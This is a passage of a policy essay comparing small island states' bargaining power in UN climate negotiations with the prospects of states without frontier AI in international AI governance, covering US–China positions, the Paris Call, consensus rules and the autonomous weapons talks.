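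None of these is a treaty, but treaties can follow quickly when the main parties want them. In March 1985 governments adopted a framework convention on the ozone layer that required no specific cuts, and thirty months later they agreed on binding limits in Montreal. A few chemical companies made most of the gases involved, which suggests that concentration can make up for some of the time pressure. The landmine ban was signed in December 1997, only fourteen months after Canada invited other governments to take part. But the United States, Russia and China stayed out of it, and an AI treaty without the United States and China would leave nearly every frontier developer free to ignore it.

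A quick declaration can also do harm. The Copenhagen Accord's figure of 2°C became the formal goal of the climate talks within a year, and the islands then spent five years trying to lower it. States without frontier AI should be careful about which declarations they sign, since a weak limit that governments adopt in a hurry could become the starting point for later negotiations.

### What the United States and China want

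The American government opposes international control of AI. At an AI summit in India in February 2026, its delegation, led by the science adviser Michael Kratsios, promoted "the rejection of global governance for the pursuit of real AI sovereignty", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). On 22 September, Trump told the UN General Assembly that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control the technology, and said, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in."

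Kratsios repeated the message in the Security Council the next day. He said worries about controlling AI were no reason to pause its development or to "constrain it with new global governance structure", and that international dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked the same meeting to make the UN the main channel for governing AI and to give developing countries more say. Xinhua's Chinese-language summary, *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026), reports that he also wanted better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, and promoted the World AI Cooperation Organization, a new intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. He warned against exclusive "small circles" that force countries to take sides. When the Council discussed technology again on 24 November, he objected to "overstretching the concept of national security" and to technological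 barriers, according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026). He probably meant American export controls on advanced chips.

China's position is more attractive to states without frontier AI because it offers them a forum. But the two powers are closer than their speeches suggest. The United States refuses to let an international body constrain its companies, while China insists that each country may choose its own technology and that no country should interfere in another's affairs. Fu proposed no specific limit on Chinese developers in either speech, as Xinhua reported them. Russia's deputy ambassador was more explicit, arguing that states should decide on controls at national level, as Shang and Tan (2026) reported in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a Chinese-language account of the September meeting.

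### The US–China arrangement on incidents

Trump and President Xi Jinping still reached some agreement on AI that week, when Xi visited Washington. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official announcements. The two governments set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and agreed to establish a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", and the Chinese government said "in November 2026". It isn't clear whether the exchange took place. The White House used the term Super Intelligence throughout its announcement, while the Chinese government used AI.

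Neither quoted passage specifies what counts as an incident, how soon one side must tell the other, or whether anyone will inform third countries, and neither limits what either country may build. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that some experts considered its steps important because working groups can keep a problem from escalating.

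The arrangement could benefit states without frontier AI even though they are not part of it. If an American agent attacked Chinese computers by accident, a phone call might prevent retaliation that would hurt many other countries. The Cold War offers an encouraging precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up their hotline in June 1963, and signed a treaty with Britain banning most nuclear tests that August. Both agreements came from a wish to avoid another crisis like the one over Cuba, though the hotline did not cause the treaty, since talks on a test ban had begun years earlier. More than a hundred countries later joined the ban. They had campaigned against fallout for years, but the three nuclear powers wrote the text.

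### The Paris Call

France tried to build a wider coalition. On 9 November 2026, Macron hosted about fifty participants, in Paris and by video, and published the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) gives the first list of signers, with six countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. By the next day, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) had added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The Canadian list also includes ten companies, and the Dutch list includes all of them except Sakana AI of Japan.

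The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting, but neither the United States nor China signed the Paris Call, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. Google and Meta did not sign either. Of the six companies in the White House Accord, only OpenAI and Anthropic also joined the Paris Call. Still, Macron got two of the most important developers to make promises to foreign governments.

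Some of those promises are fairly specific. Developers commit to disclosing their models' capabilities and known risks, and to having ways to shut models down, even during training and internal use. They will support tests by independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves a lot of room for judgment. The signers also want a common framework for evaluating models and an early warning system. The Élysée's version of the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch text both list verification among the urgent tasks, but the Canadian version omits the word.

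In the Paris Call, governments recognise that the law needs to settle who is responsible for large-scale damage, "including where harm crosses borders", which should interest any country that might suffer from someone else's AI. Unlike the climate decision on loss and damage, the Paris Call doesn't rule out liability. But it says that clearer rules should also give AI companies "legal certainty", which a low cap on what they have to pay could provide.

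The declaration sets no shared limits on risk. The French Center for AI Safety, one of the organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, said the declaration lacked teeth. Like the High Ambition Coalition of 2015, it brought rich and poor countries together outside the formal UN talks. But the Marshall Islands led that coalition, which had almost a hundred members, made at least a rough demand on temperature and, by the last days of the talks, included the United States.

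### Whether the climate talks were any easier

The climate talks were also contested. In July 1997 the American Senate voted 95–0 against joining any climate treaty that did not also commit developing countries to limit their emissions. President George W. Bush, who rejected the Kyoto Protocol in 2001, was still in office when AOSIS made its demand in Poznań. A year later, in Copenhagen, American and Chinese officials blamed each other for the lack of progress. This suggests that a coalition of vulnerable states can survive a hostile American government and be ready when a friendlier one arrives.

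But the islands won only after the hostility eased. In November 2014, President Barack Obama and Xi jointly announced in Beijing what each country would do about its emissions. That removed the main excuse each had used for waiting, and the Paris conference opened a year later. The precedent supports patience more than confidence, because vulnerable states kept pressing their demand through years of great-power conflict but needed the conflict to ease before they could get it into a treaty.

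AI rivalry may also be harder to ease than rivalry over emissions. A country that cut its emissions alone might lose some industry to competitors, but it had no reason to fear defeat in a war. Governments do fear that limiting AI alone could lead to such a defeat. The nuclear treaties of the 1960s are evidence that military rivals can accept limits, but those treaties let the superpowers keep the weapons they already had.

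Experts in the two countries at least describe similar dangers. Wasil and Durgin collected public statements from both and found concern about AI that escapes human control and about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves itself faster and faster. A Chinese standards committee told companies to be cautious with models that can deceive people or copy themselves. Chinese and Western scientists jointly recommended in 2023 that any system that crosses certain red lines be shut down immediately. But Wasil and Durgin looked specifically for statements that acknowledged such risks, so their collection can't show how many officials share these worries or would give up an advantage because of them.

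Governments have changed their positions on AI declarations quickly. The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which recognised substantial risks at the frontier of AI. In February 2025, China signed a declaration at an AI summit in Paris, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025). The United Kingdom signed the Paris Call less than two years later. The American position could also shift under another president, or under this one after a serious accident.

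### What could change

Speed is the difference that states without frontier AI can do least about. They can prepare wording and choose negotiators in advance, but only the developers and their governments can slow the technology down, and outsiders would be negotiating to get them to agree to that. Frontier AI development will probably stay concentrated for some years because it requires so much money and so many chips. If it becomes less concentrated, open models are likely to be the reason, and they would make any limit harder to enforce.

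Rivalry could ease sooner. The clearest sign would be a joint American and Chinese statement naming at least one capability that neither government would allow its own developers to build or release, with some way for each to check on the other. This would resemble the 2014 Beijing announcement, but with verification. Further meetings of the dialogue would be much weaker evidence, since governments can exchange views for years without changing anything. A smaller but useful sign would be either government using the new channel to report an embarrassing accident at one of its own companies before the other found out.

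Trump and Xi have agreed to meet again at the G20 summit in Florida. The United Kingdom leads the G20 in 2027, and its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, has promised to use that year to seek a single set of global standards for safe AI development. The G20 includes the United States and China but not most of the states those standards would affect.

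## Whether consensus rules help vulnerable states or block them

Most small states have no seat in the G20, but every party to the UNFCCC has a seat in its negotiations. Because the parties decide by consensus, any of them can object to a text and may stop it. This may help vulnerable states, but Saudi Arabia has the same right to object as Tuvalu, and the United States and China would have it too in AI talks under the same rule.

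### The voting rule that governments never adopted

The parties to the UNFCCC ended up with consensus because they could not agree on how to vote. At their first conference, in Berlin in 1995, they had to adopt rules of procedure, and the treaty required them to do this by consensus. The secretariat had prepared an ordinary draft, in which rule 42 would have let a two-thirds majority decide if every effort at consensus failed. Most UN bodies allow voting in at least some circumstances, according to Grist.

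Depledge (2024), in *The challenge of consensus decision-making in UN climate negotiations*, blames the deadlock mainly on oil exporters, led by Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, who wanted no voting on matters of substance. American lobbyists with ties to the oil and car industries advised them, and openly passed notes to their delegates during meetings until the chair barred anyone without a government badge from the floor. The exporters had clear reason to oppose voting, because AOSIS and Germany had already drafted protocols with binding emissions cuts, and a two-thirds majority might have adopted one over the exporters' objections.

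Rich countries share some of the blame. The United States and France, among others, insisted on consensus for decisions about money, because donors would always lose a vote to the more numerous recipients. One compromise would have required separate majorities of donors and recipients, but the United States and some EU countries rejected it. Three decades later, the parties still apply the draft rules "with the exception of draft rule 42", in the words of the UNFCCC's edition, and the adoption of the rules is the oldest unresolved item on the conference agenda.

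So the islands have the power to withhold consent because of opponents who wanted to stop a strong treaty. Not every island state has wanted to keep that power. Papua New Guinea, an AOSIS member, called for voting at Cancún in 2010 and got a mixed response (Scoop, *Mixed responses to PNG's call for voting at Cancun*). The treaty allows a three-quarters majority to amend it, so the following year Papua New Guinea and Mexico tried to get round the deadlock by proposing an amendment that would add a voting rule. Each government would then have had to ratify the amendment, which could have left some parties under the new rule and others under the old one. The proposal never attracted enough support, and the parties have not discussed it since 2018.

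A vote probably would not have helped the islands in Paris. Under a two-thirds rule, with all 195 countries voting, a text would have needed 130 votes, and the usual counts of governments that supported 1.5°C were 106 and 114. The rule would also have made it harder for the islands to block a text, because that would have taken 66 votes and AOSIS had 39. The LDCs could have made up the difference, but the major emitters could have tried to win some of them over with money.

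### A worked example of hold-out power

Consensus gave the islands hold-out power, the influence a party gains when others need its agreement and would lose more than it would if talks failed. The right to object is only part of this power, as the example in the table shows. The numbers are illustrative and represent how much each side values each result. The last column applies both to the islands in the climate talks and to states without frontier AI.

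| Result | Major emitters | AI developers' home states | Vulnerable states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak text (2°C only, or a loose AI risk line) | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Strict text (both temperatures, or a strict AI risk line) | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| No deal | 0 | 8 | 2 |

Suppose the major emitters offer a text that names only 2°C. The islands value this text at 1 and no deal at 2, so their threat to refuse is credible. The emitters must then choose between no deal, worth 0 to them, and a text that names both 1.5°C and 2°C, worth 9. They concede and offer the text with both limits, which the islands accept because they value it at 4.

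The emitters may suspect that the islands are bluffing, but they would need to be at least 90% sure for insisting on 2°C to be worthwhile. Conceding gives them 9 for certain. Insisting gives them 10 if the islands accept and nothing if they refuse, which averages 10 × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of refusal. That average is below 9 once *p* is above 0.1.

Now suppose that the United States and China offer a loose AI risk line. States without frontier AI value it at 1, so their refusal is just as credible as the islands' was. But the home states value no deal at 8 and a strict line at only 5. If *p* is the probability of refusal, insisting on the loose line is worth 9 × (1 − *p*) + 8 × *p* = 9 − *p* to them. That is at least 8 even if refusal is certain, so they have no reason to accept the strict line, and the vulnerable states can only block the loose one.

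A refusal therefore works only if the vulnerable states prefer no deal to the weak text and the powerful states prefer the strict text to no deal. In the climate case, the first condition could fail if the weak text came with enough money to raise its value to the islands from 1 to 3. The islands would then be better off accepting it, and emitters who knew this would have no reason to concede.

The 8 matters most in the AI case. It is a guess, based on the American government's opposition to international control and on both powers' fear of falling behind. A serious accident at home could push it below 5, and the same refusal would then succeed. Reliable ways to check on a rival might also help, because a government that no longer worried about the other side cheating could value a strict line at more than 8.

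### Whose objections counted

Unlike in the example, an objection in the climate talks does not always stop a text. The outcome depends on who objects, how many others join in and who is presiding. The parties have never formally defined consensus, and Depledge finds that presiding officers have handled objections in very different ways.

In Copenhagen in 2009, six countries openly opposed the Accord, and the conference could not adopt it. Tuvalu was one of them, and its negotiator, Ian Fry, compared the money on offer to thirty pieces of silver. But the Maldives, which was just as exposed to rising seas, urged the others to accept the Accord. The two governments disagreed about whether a weak deal was worse than none.

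The objectors in Copenhagen stopped the conference from adopting the Accord, but its 2°C limit still became the formal goal a year later. The emitters could get much of what they wanted from a political declaration, even without a formal agreement. In 2015, however, they wanted a treaty that nearly every country would join, so they needed the conference to adopt the text.

Bolivia was the only country to object to the Cancún agreements in 2010, which it considered too weak. The president of the conference, Patricia Espinosa of Mexico, overruled it and declared that one delegation "does not have the right to veto". Her decision helped the islands, even though Bolivia's complaint resembled their own, because the agreements included the review of the 2°C limit that later helped their case.

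Overruling a large country is riskier. In Doha in 2012, Russia asked to speak, with support from Belarus and Ukraine, but the conference president ignored it and declared an amendment to the Kyoto Protocol adopted. The following June, Russia demanded a debate on how the parties take decisions, and the dispute blocked the work of one of the UNFCCC's standing committees for a whole session. Few small states could disrupt the talks for that long over a grievance of their own, and Nicaragua did not do so after the French ignored it in Paris.

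At the 2018 climate conference in Katowice, the United States and three other oil producers refused to "welcome" the IPCC's 1.5°C report, and nobody overruled them. The final decision welcomed only the report's "timely completion". The four governments kept the conference from endorsing the findings, but they could not change the findings or stop other countries from basing new targets on them.

When the parties do not finish an item, draft rule 16 puts it on the agenda of the next session. Power Shift Africa's *What Is Rule 16 of the UNFCCC?* describes how this happened in June 2026 to a text on the global goal for adapting to climate change, which negotiators deferred to COP31. A government content with the status quo loses nothing by the delay. The islands can delay an item too, but they face more warming while they wait.

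AOSIS had its worst experience of the consensus rule in Dubai in December 2023. During the talks, its chair, Cedric Schuster of Samoa, said the islands would "not sign our death certificate" and could not accept a text without strong commitments to phase out fossil fuels. The conference president, Sultan Al Jaber, then declared the final agreement adopted while the islands' delegates were still outside the room. Anne Rasmussen, the alliance's lead negotiator, told the conference that this confused her. AOSIS also complained of a "litany of loopholes" in the text, as The Conversation reported. The agreement "calls on" countries to move away from fossil fuels, wording that fossil fuel producers had approved.

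An absent delegation cannot object, so there was consensus as the term is usually understood. Al Jaber may have made an honest mistake about who was in the room, and AOSIS did not ask the conference to undo the decision. Large countries have had more success with last-minute objections. Two years earlier, in Glasgow, objections from China, India and South Africa led the conference to replace the "phaseout" of coal with "phase down" in the closing session. Small delegations that negotiate as a group of 39 also need time to agree among themselves, which a president in a hurry may not give them.

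The alliance repeated its warning before COP30, held in Belém, Brazil, in November 2025. Its new chair, Ilana Seid of Palau, wrote in *What Small Islands Need From COP30* that AOSIS would "not join a consensus that signs away our future." The conference's main decision did not mention fossil fuels, but AOSIS let it pass, and Seid said afterwards that no decision would have been worse. If other governments believe the islands prefer a weak text to none, they can safely offer them one.

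Some vulnerable countries, though not all AOSIS members, carried out the threat a year later, when they helped reject the Antalya Pact. It is too early to know whether the refusal will lead to a stronger text at the next conference or only another year's delay.

The parties still adopted the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement without a voting rule. Depledge acknowledges this but says many people think the talks would have moved faster with one. In 2022 a delegate from Bangladesh, one of the most vulnerable large countries, complained that consensus produced "lowest common denominator" results. Consensus had helped his country in Paris, when it refused to give up 1.5°C, so he was not simply siding with whoever had lost most recently.

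### The talks on autonomous weapons

The closest AI test of consensus rules is the talks on autonomous weapons, which can kill without a human giving the final order to fire. Governments have discussed these weapons for about 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 parties and separate protocols on particular weapons. The parties decide by consensus and, unlike in the climate talks, have no tradition of overruling a lone objector, so a country that builds the weapons can block limits on them.

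Consensus did produce a text defining lethal autonomous weapons in September 2026. On the last scheduled day of a meeting of government experts, diplomats feared that American and Russian opposition would prevent any result, according to Le Poidevin's *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (2026). Nearly 130 countries agreed on the text the next day, Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports. That month, more than 70 states also declared that they were ready to start negotiating a treaty in November, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the experts' text "the floor".

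The convention's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, and Russia blocked its agenda on the first day. Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told Deen (2026), in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, that the dispute was over the European Union's right to speak and that it limited delegates to informal meetings all week. Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries had proposed negotiations on binding rules. By midweek, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. If all 98 were parties to the convention, they made up about three-quarters of its members, which would be enough to win a vote under the climate talks' draft rule 42.

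Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the text as it changed:

| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | All the main parts in brackets, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain |
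| Friday night | An instrument with binding and non-binding parts, at first "with the presumption of a protocol" and then without it |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Løvold publishes with Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and he had to rely partly on what delegates said in the corridors about closed meetings. But others describe the result in much the same way. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that governments have two years to suggest rules that could be binding or optional. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces a statement from the Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, calling the mandate "a significant step forward". Nakamitsu was more cautious,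 saying people could see the glass as half full or half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

The pattern fits the second half of the worked example well. The New Indian Express's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that most states favoured a binding agreement and that those with the technology, including the United States and Russia, were reluctant. The reluctant states could accept having no mandate. The majority could have refused the weak text, but most of its members seem to have thought a weak mandate was better than none, so they kept making concessions through the night. Russia's delegation reportedly said it had no instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations of any kind. Whether or not that was true, it was a good bargaining position, because other states can't persuade diplomats to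 concede something they have no authority to concede.

The weapons talks are probably a harder case than some limits on frontier AI would be. Russia is fighting a war in which drones cause many of the casualties, so it has an obvious reason to avoid new limits on its weapons. No government gains in the same way if a terrorist group uses a chatbot to make a biological weapon, so the United States and China might prefer a limit against that to no deal. Other limits would be harder to agree on, like those in the weapons talks, especially a limit on AI that speeds up AI research, which both powers might see as the way to beat the other.

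Russia has no leading frontier AI developer, yet it did more than anyone to weaken the text, so countries do not divide neatly into builders and victims. If the United States and China agreed on where to draw a line on AI risk and took it to a forum that decides by consensus, a third country could still block it over a dispute of its own. States without frontier AI would then have good reason to dislike the consensus rule.

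### What a majority can do

The General Assembly decides by vote, and each member has one vote. In October 2026, 163 states, more than four-fifths of the UN's members, supported its resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. A month later, a handful of countries prevented the review conference from using the word "negotiate".

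The resolution could not have stopped them, because General Assembly resolutions on such subjects are recommendations. The Security Council can bind every UN member, but the United States, China and Russia each have a veto. The General Assembly can also adopt the text of a treaty. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked agreement on an arms trade treaty at a consensus conference. Supporters then took the same text to the Assembly, which approved it within a week by 154 votes to 3. But a treaty binds only the countries that join it. The United States signed the arms treaty but never ratified it, Russia did not join, and China joined seven years after the vote.

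The treaty banning nuclear weapons is a less encouraging example. In 2017, 122 countries voted for it at a UN conference, but none of the nine nuclear-armed countries has joined. Singapore, which now proposes a framework convention on AI, abstained. A ban on dangerous AI that covered only countries without frontier developers would have the same weakness. It might still help those countries if it closed their markets to models that crossed the line, but it would not stop developers elsewhere from building such models.

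A majority can accomplish more when it does not need powerful states to act. The General Assembly can request an advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice by majority vote. Vanuatu and its supporters obtained the court's opinion on climate change through the Assembly, though nobody called for a vote on their request. States without frontier AI could use the same route to ask what a government owes its neighbours when a company on its territory develops an AI system that harms them. Neither the United States nor China could veto the request, though the opinion would not bind them.

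The majority that wants a treaty on autonomous weapons could also negotiate one outside the convention. Rauf told Deen that treaty supporters are increasingly willing to do this if the talks remain blocked, perhaps in a version of the "Oslo Process". Norway began that process in 2007 by moving negotiations on cluster bombs out of the same convention, and within two years it had a treaty banning them, without the United States, Russia or China. The prospect of such a treaty might put some pressure on the countries that block the official talks. But if they stayed out of the treaties on landmines and cluster bombs, they may stay out of this one too.

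The ozone treaty requires less than consensus but more than a simple majority for some decisions. Its parties can tighten the cuts in gases the treaty already covers by a two-thirds vote, if that includes a majority of developing countries and a majority of the others. The decision binds even the parties that voted against it. In practice, the parties have always reached consensus, perhaps because none could be sure of blocking a vote. An AI convention could similarly require separate majorities of the states that build frontier AI and the states that do not. But with only two main builders, each would probably insist on a veto before joining.

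### Evidence that would settle the question

The argument over consensus is mostly about how much the states that build frontier AI would lose without an agreement. A right to object is valuable to other states if the builders would lose a lot, but it mainly protects the builders if they would lose little. Speeches are poor evidence of how much a government would lose, because one that badly wants a deal has good reason to hide it.

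A change of wording would be better evidence. If the United States or China accepted a stricter AI risk line than it had proposed, and did so because other governments refused to consent to the looser one, hold-out power would exist on AI as it did in Paris. The evidence would have to show that the refusal caused the concession, since a government may also change its mind after an accident or under pressure from its own voters. Drafts would help, such as those that show how the text on autonomous weapons changed overnight.

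The autonomous weapons talks will provide some evidence by 2028. If Russia and the United States accept a binding protocol after treaty supporters seriously prepare to leave, that will show that refusal can work even against states that are content with no deal. If the parties spend two more years on an optional text and the supporters accept it again, that will favour the view that consensus works against the supporters.

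Singapore's proposed convention could provide an earlier sign. At its first meetings, governments would have to settle the rules of procedure, including whether to allow a vote as a last resort. In Berlin, the oil exporters fought hard against allowing votes because they expected to lose them. If the United States and China did the same over AI, that would show they too expected to gain more from consensus than states without frontier AI would.

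## Whether states without frontier AI have the islands' unity and moral claim

One small state's refusal rarely stops an agreement, as Bolivia found in Cancún. The islands did better when 39 governments refused together, and it helped that nobody could blame a country like Tuvalu for the rising sea. States without frontier AI outnumber the members of AOSIS by about five to one. But they have not yet agreed on what they want, and a possible AI catastrophe is harder to show people than a flooded village.

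### How AOSIS keeps one position

AOSIS has no charter, regular budget or permanent secretariat. Twenty-four island states founded it, led by the Maldives, Vanuatu and Trinidad and Tobago. The chair rotates among members every few years, and the chair's diplomats at the UN in New York do much of the daily work.

During the climate talks, AOSIS members meet every day to agree on what they will say. Each subject, such as finance or emissions cuts, has a coordinator who follows it and speaks for the whole group in meetings. The members also share advisers, and in the early years FIELD, a group of environmental lawyers in London, helped them draft legal texts. Rich governments have paid for some of the preparation. EBSCO's reference entry on the alliance lists three workshops around the turn of the century. The first covered the Kyoto Protocol's scheme for financing emissions cuts in poorer countries,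 and New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland sponsored the third.

This arrangement works only if the members want roughly the same things. A joint position is a compromise, so every member gives something up by joining, and members with unusual interests give up the most. Betzold and colleagues examined whether AOSIS had stayed united as the climate agenda grew to include forests, carbon markets and shipping. They collected 176 written submissions to the UNFCCC by the alliance or its members since 1995, and recorded who signed each one and what it covered. They also counted who supported and opposed whom in open meetings between 2007 and 2009, looked at who sat on the national delegations, and interviewed delegates.

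The table shows what share of the references to emissions cuts and to adaptation to climate change came from AOSIS as a group. The rest came from members writing alone or with other countries.

| Period | Emissions cuts | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| 1995–2000 | 71% | 89% |
| 2001–2005 | 72% | 64% |
| 2006–2011 | 19% | 43% |

In the last period, 23 members sent in their own views on emissions cuts, up from four in the period before. This does not necessarily mean the coalition was falling apart, because the researchers found that most of the submissions repeated the group's position or added detail to it. Some tested ideas that the group could later adopt. Tuvalu, for example, proposed extending a levy on carbon trading to raise more money for adaptation, several other islands backed the idea, and AOSIS then adopted it.

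Forests did divide the alliance. Papua New Guinea, Guyana and Suriname have large tropical forests and wanted the carbon market to pay for protecting them, but Tuvalu opposed using the market this way. At a meeting in Bonn in August 2009, Papua New Guinea and Tuvalu openly disagreed about how to count the carbon that forests store. AOSIS never made a joint submission on paying countries to stop deforestation, so its members argued for their own positions and kept the dispute away from the subjects they agreed on.

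The Copenhagen Accord caused a more personal dispute. In 2010 Barbados, Belize, the Maldives, the Marshall Islands and Singapore wanted to use its contents in later negotiations, but Cuba and Tuvalu strongly opposed this. One AOSIS delegate told the researchers that some members suspected a betrayal, but that the group had to move on. Another said, "we can't fight amongst ourselves, because we are not the enemy." A delegate from mountainous Samoa said his country gave Tuvalu space to speak because people would listen to it more.

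Betzold and colleagues conclude that AOSIS remained a tightly coordinated coalition. Their evidence ends in 2011 and consists mostly of governments' public statements, so it can't reveal disputes that members kept private. The old disagreement over weak deals continues. AOSIS members took different sides on the Antalya Pact in November 2026.

Most of the islands also belong to the G77, which causes another strain. Observatoire Multilatéralisme, a French site on multilateral diplomacy, counts this membership as a strength because the bloc is influential in the climate talks. But the bloc also includes Saudi Arabia and negotiates alongside China. The islands have coped by working through the bloc on money and technology, where poor countries mostly agree, and breaking with it when they wanted deeper emissions cuts. At the first UNFCCC conference, in 1995, India helped them by rallying a large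 group of developing countries, without the oil exporters, to support stronger commitments for rich countries.

States without frontier AI would have a similar problem with the G77. China builds frontier AI, speaks alongside the bloc and offers its members technology. A coalition that wanted strict limits on both Chinese and American models would risk losing that offer.

### What developing countries ask for

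National leaders now routinely discuss AI in their UN speeches. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about it in September, slightly above the earlier count of 128 and up from three in 2017. These totals matter less than what the speakers meant, because they count a president who worries that his country will get too little AI the same as one who worries that it will get too much.

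The Global Dialogue on AI Governance shows which worry is more common in poorer countries. The UN General Assembly set up the Dialogue in 2025 as an annual meeting for governments, companies, researchers and campaigners. It covers only civilian uses of AI and can't adopt rules. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026.

In its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the South Centre, a research and policy body that belongs to developing countries, called AI "first and foremost a development issue" for the Global South. The statement lists seven priorities. The South Centre wants developing countries to control the use of their national data and benefit from it, and to get money for infrastructure, including from a proposed Global Fund on AI. It wants rich countries to be required to share technology. It also wants more training partnerships,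 more open-source AI, and rules that work together without being identical. Finally, it wants developing countries to have a real part in setting standards, safety approaches and methods of evaluation.

The statement doesn't mention catastrophe, and two of the priorities could conflict with a strict AI risk line. Open-source models appeal to poor countries, which can adapt them to their own languages and avoid depending on one supplier, but nobody can withdraw a dangerous model once it is released. Rules that differ by country suit governments with different needs, but a limit on catastrophic risk is only as effective as it is in the least strict country that hosts a frontier developer. Both conflicts are avoidable. Governments could promote open models below a capability threshold and forbid them above it, and they could write most of their AI rules separately while sharing one limit on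 catastrophic risk.

Campaigners from developing countries are angrier about the industry and ask for more. Just before the Dialogue opened, two networks of civil society groups, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, issued a joint statement accusing AI companies of exploiting the South's workers, minerals, land, energy and water. Lean (2026), in *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance*, reports that they want a public computing facility for researchers in developing countries, a binding treaty on corporate abuses, and development that follows the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty about a danger is no excuse for ignoring it. They also want cooperation on AI to follow "common but differentiated responsibilities", a phrase from the climate talks meaning that every country must act but those with more responsibility and money must do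 more.

The networks do ask for a red line of sorts, a worldwide moratorium on selling and using AI that seriously threatens human rights. Their examples are remote biometric recognition, social scoring, spyware and autonomous weapons. People already use AI in all these ways, often on the citizens of poor countries. The examples don't include an AI system that escapes human control, although the precautionary principle would clearly cover it.

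Small islands have their own version of the development argument. Mohamed Shareef, a consultant in the Maldives, reviewed 14 island states' AI strategies and consulted officials and other practitioners in the Maldives, Tonga and Papua New Guinea. In *The Amplified Sovereignty Paradox*, a presentation for the International Telecommunication Union (Shareef, 2026), he describes small islands as "stress tests" for AI governance because they lack the spare money and staff that let larger states hide their problems. Many have one to five specialists in their data-protection or digital regulator. They can't train large models at home, so they rent foreign ones and have little idea how these work.

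Shareef's best example is a minister who must choose between a foreign cyclone model that nobody in the country can inspect and no early warning at all. Any sensible minister would take the model, so Shareef asks for protections that a small office could enforce, such as 30 days' notice before a supplier changes a model and a human review within about three days when someone disputes an automated decision. He also wants islands to pool their auditors and buying power through regional bodies in the Caribbean, the Pacific and the Indian Ocean.

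Such an alliance would resemble AOSIS, with shared experts and a common front, but its opponents would be the companies that supply its members' governments with software. Shareef's argument does not involve catastrophic risk. An alliance formed to get better terms from AI companies could later ask for a line on catastrophic AI risk, since it would already have staff and its members would be used to working together. But it could also come to depend on the companies' goodwill.

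### Who signed the Finnish and Norwegian statement

The call to control frontier AI that Finland and Norway led on 21 September 2026 came from a very different group from the small island states. Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson (2026), in *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls*, call it a club of Western presidents and prime ministers. They report that Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, texted Mark Carney of Canada, who replied within ten minutes, "Of course. We're in." At about the same time, Carney was discussing AI regulation with President Macron on Saint Pierre and Miquelon, a French archipelago off Newfoundland.

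The signers want companies to accept mandatory tests before releasing a model and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to share reports of serious incidents and make sure every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. They also want to strengthen oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI", a phrase that seems meant for the governments the South Centre speaks for. The version that Finland's president published has signers from 20 countries. The president and prime minister both signed, which is probably why press reports counted 21.

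| Region | First signers |
|---|---|
| Europe | Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain; also the President of the European Commission |
| Middle East and Central Asia | Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates |
| Africa | Kenya, South Africa |
| Asia and the Pacific | Australia, Singapore |
| Americas | Canada |

Singapore is the only AOSIS member in the table, although Bahrain, Iceland and Ireland are also islands. The table includes no least developed countries, and more than half of the countries in it are European. No state from Latin America, the Caribbean or South Asia was among the first signers.

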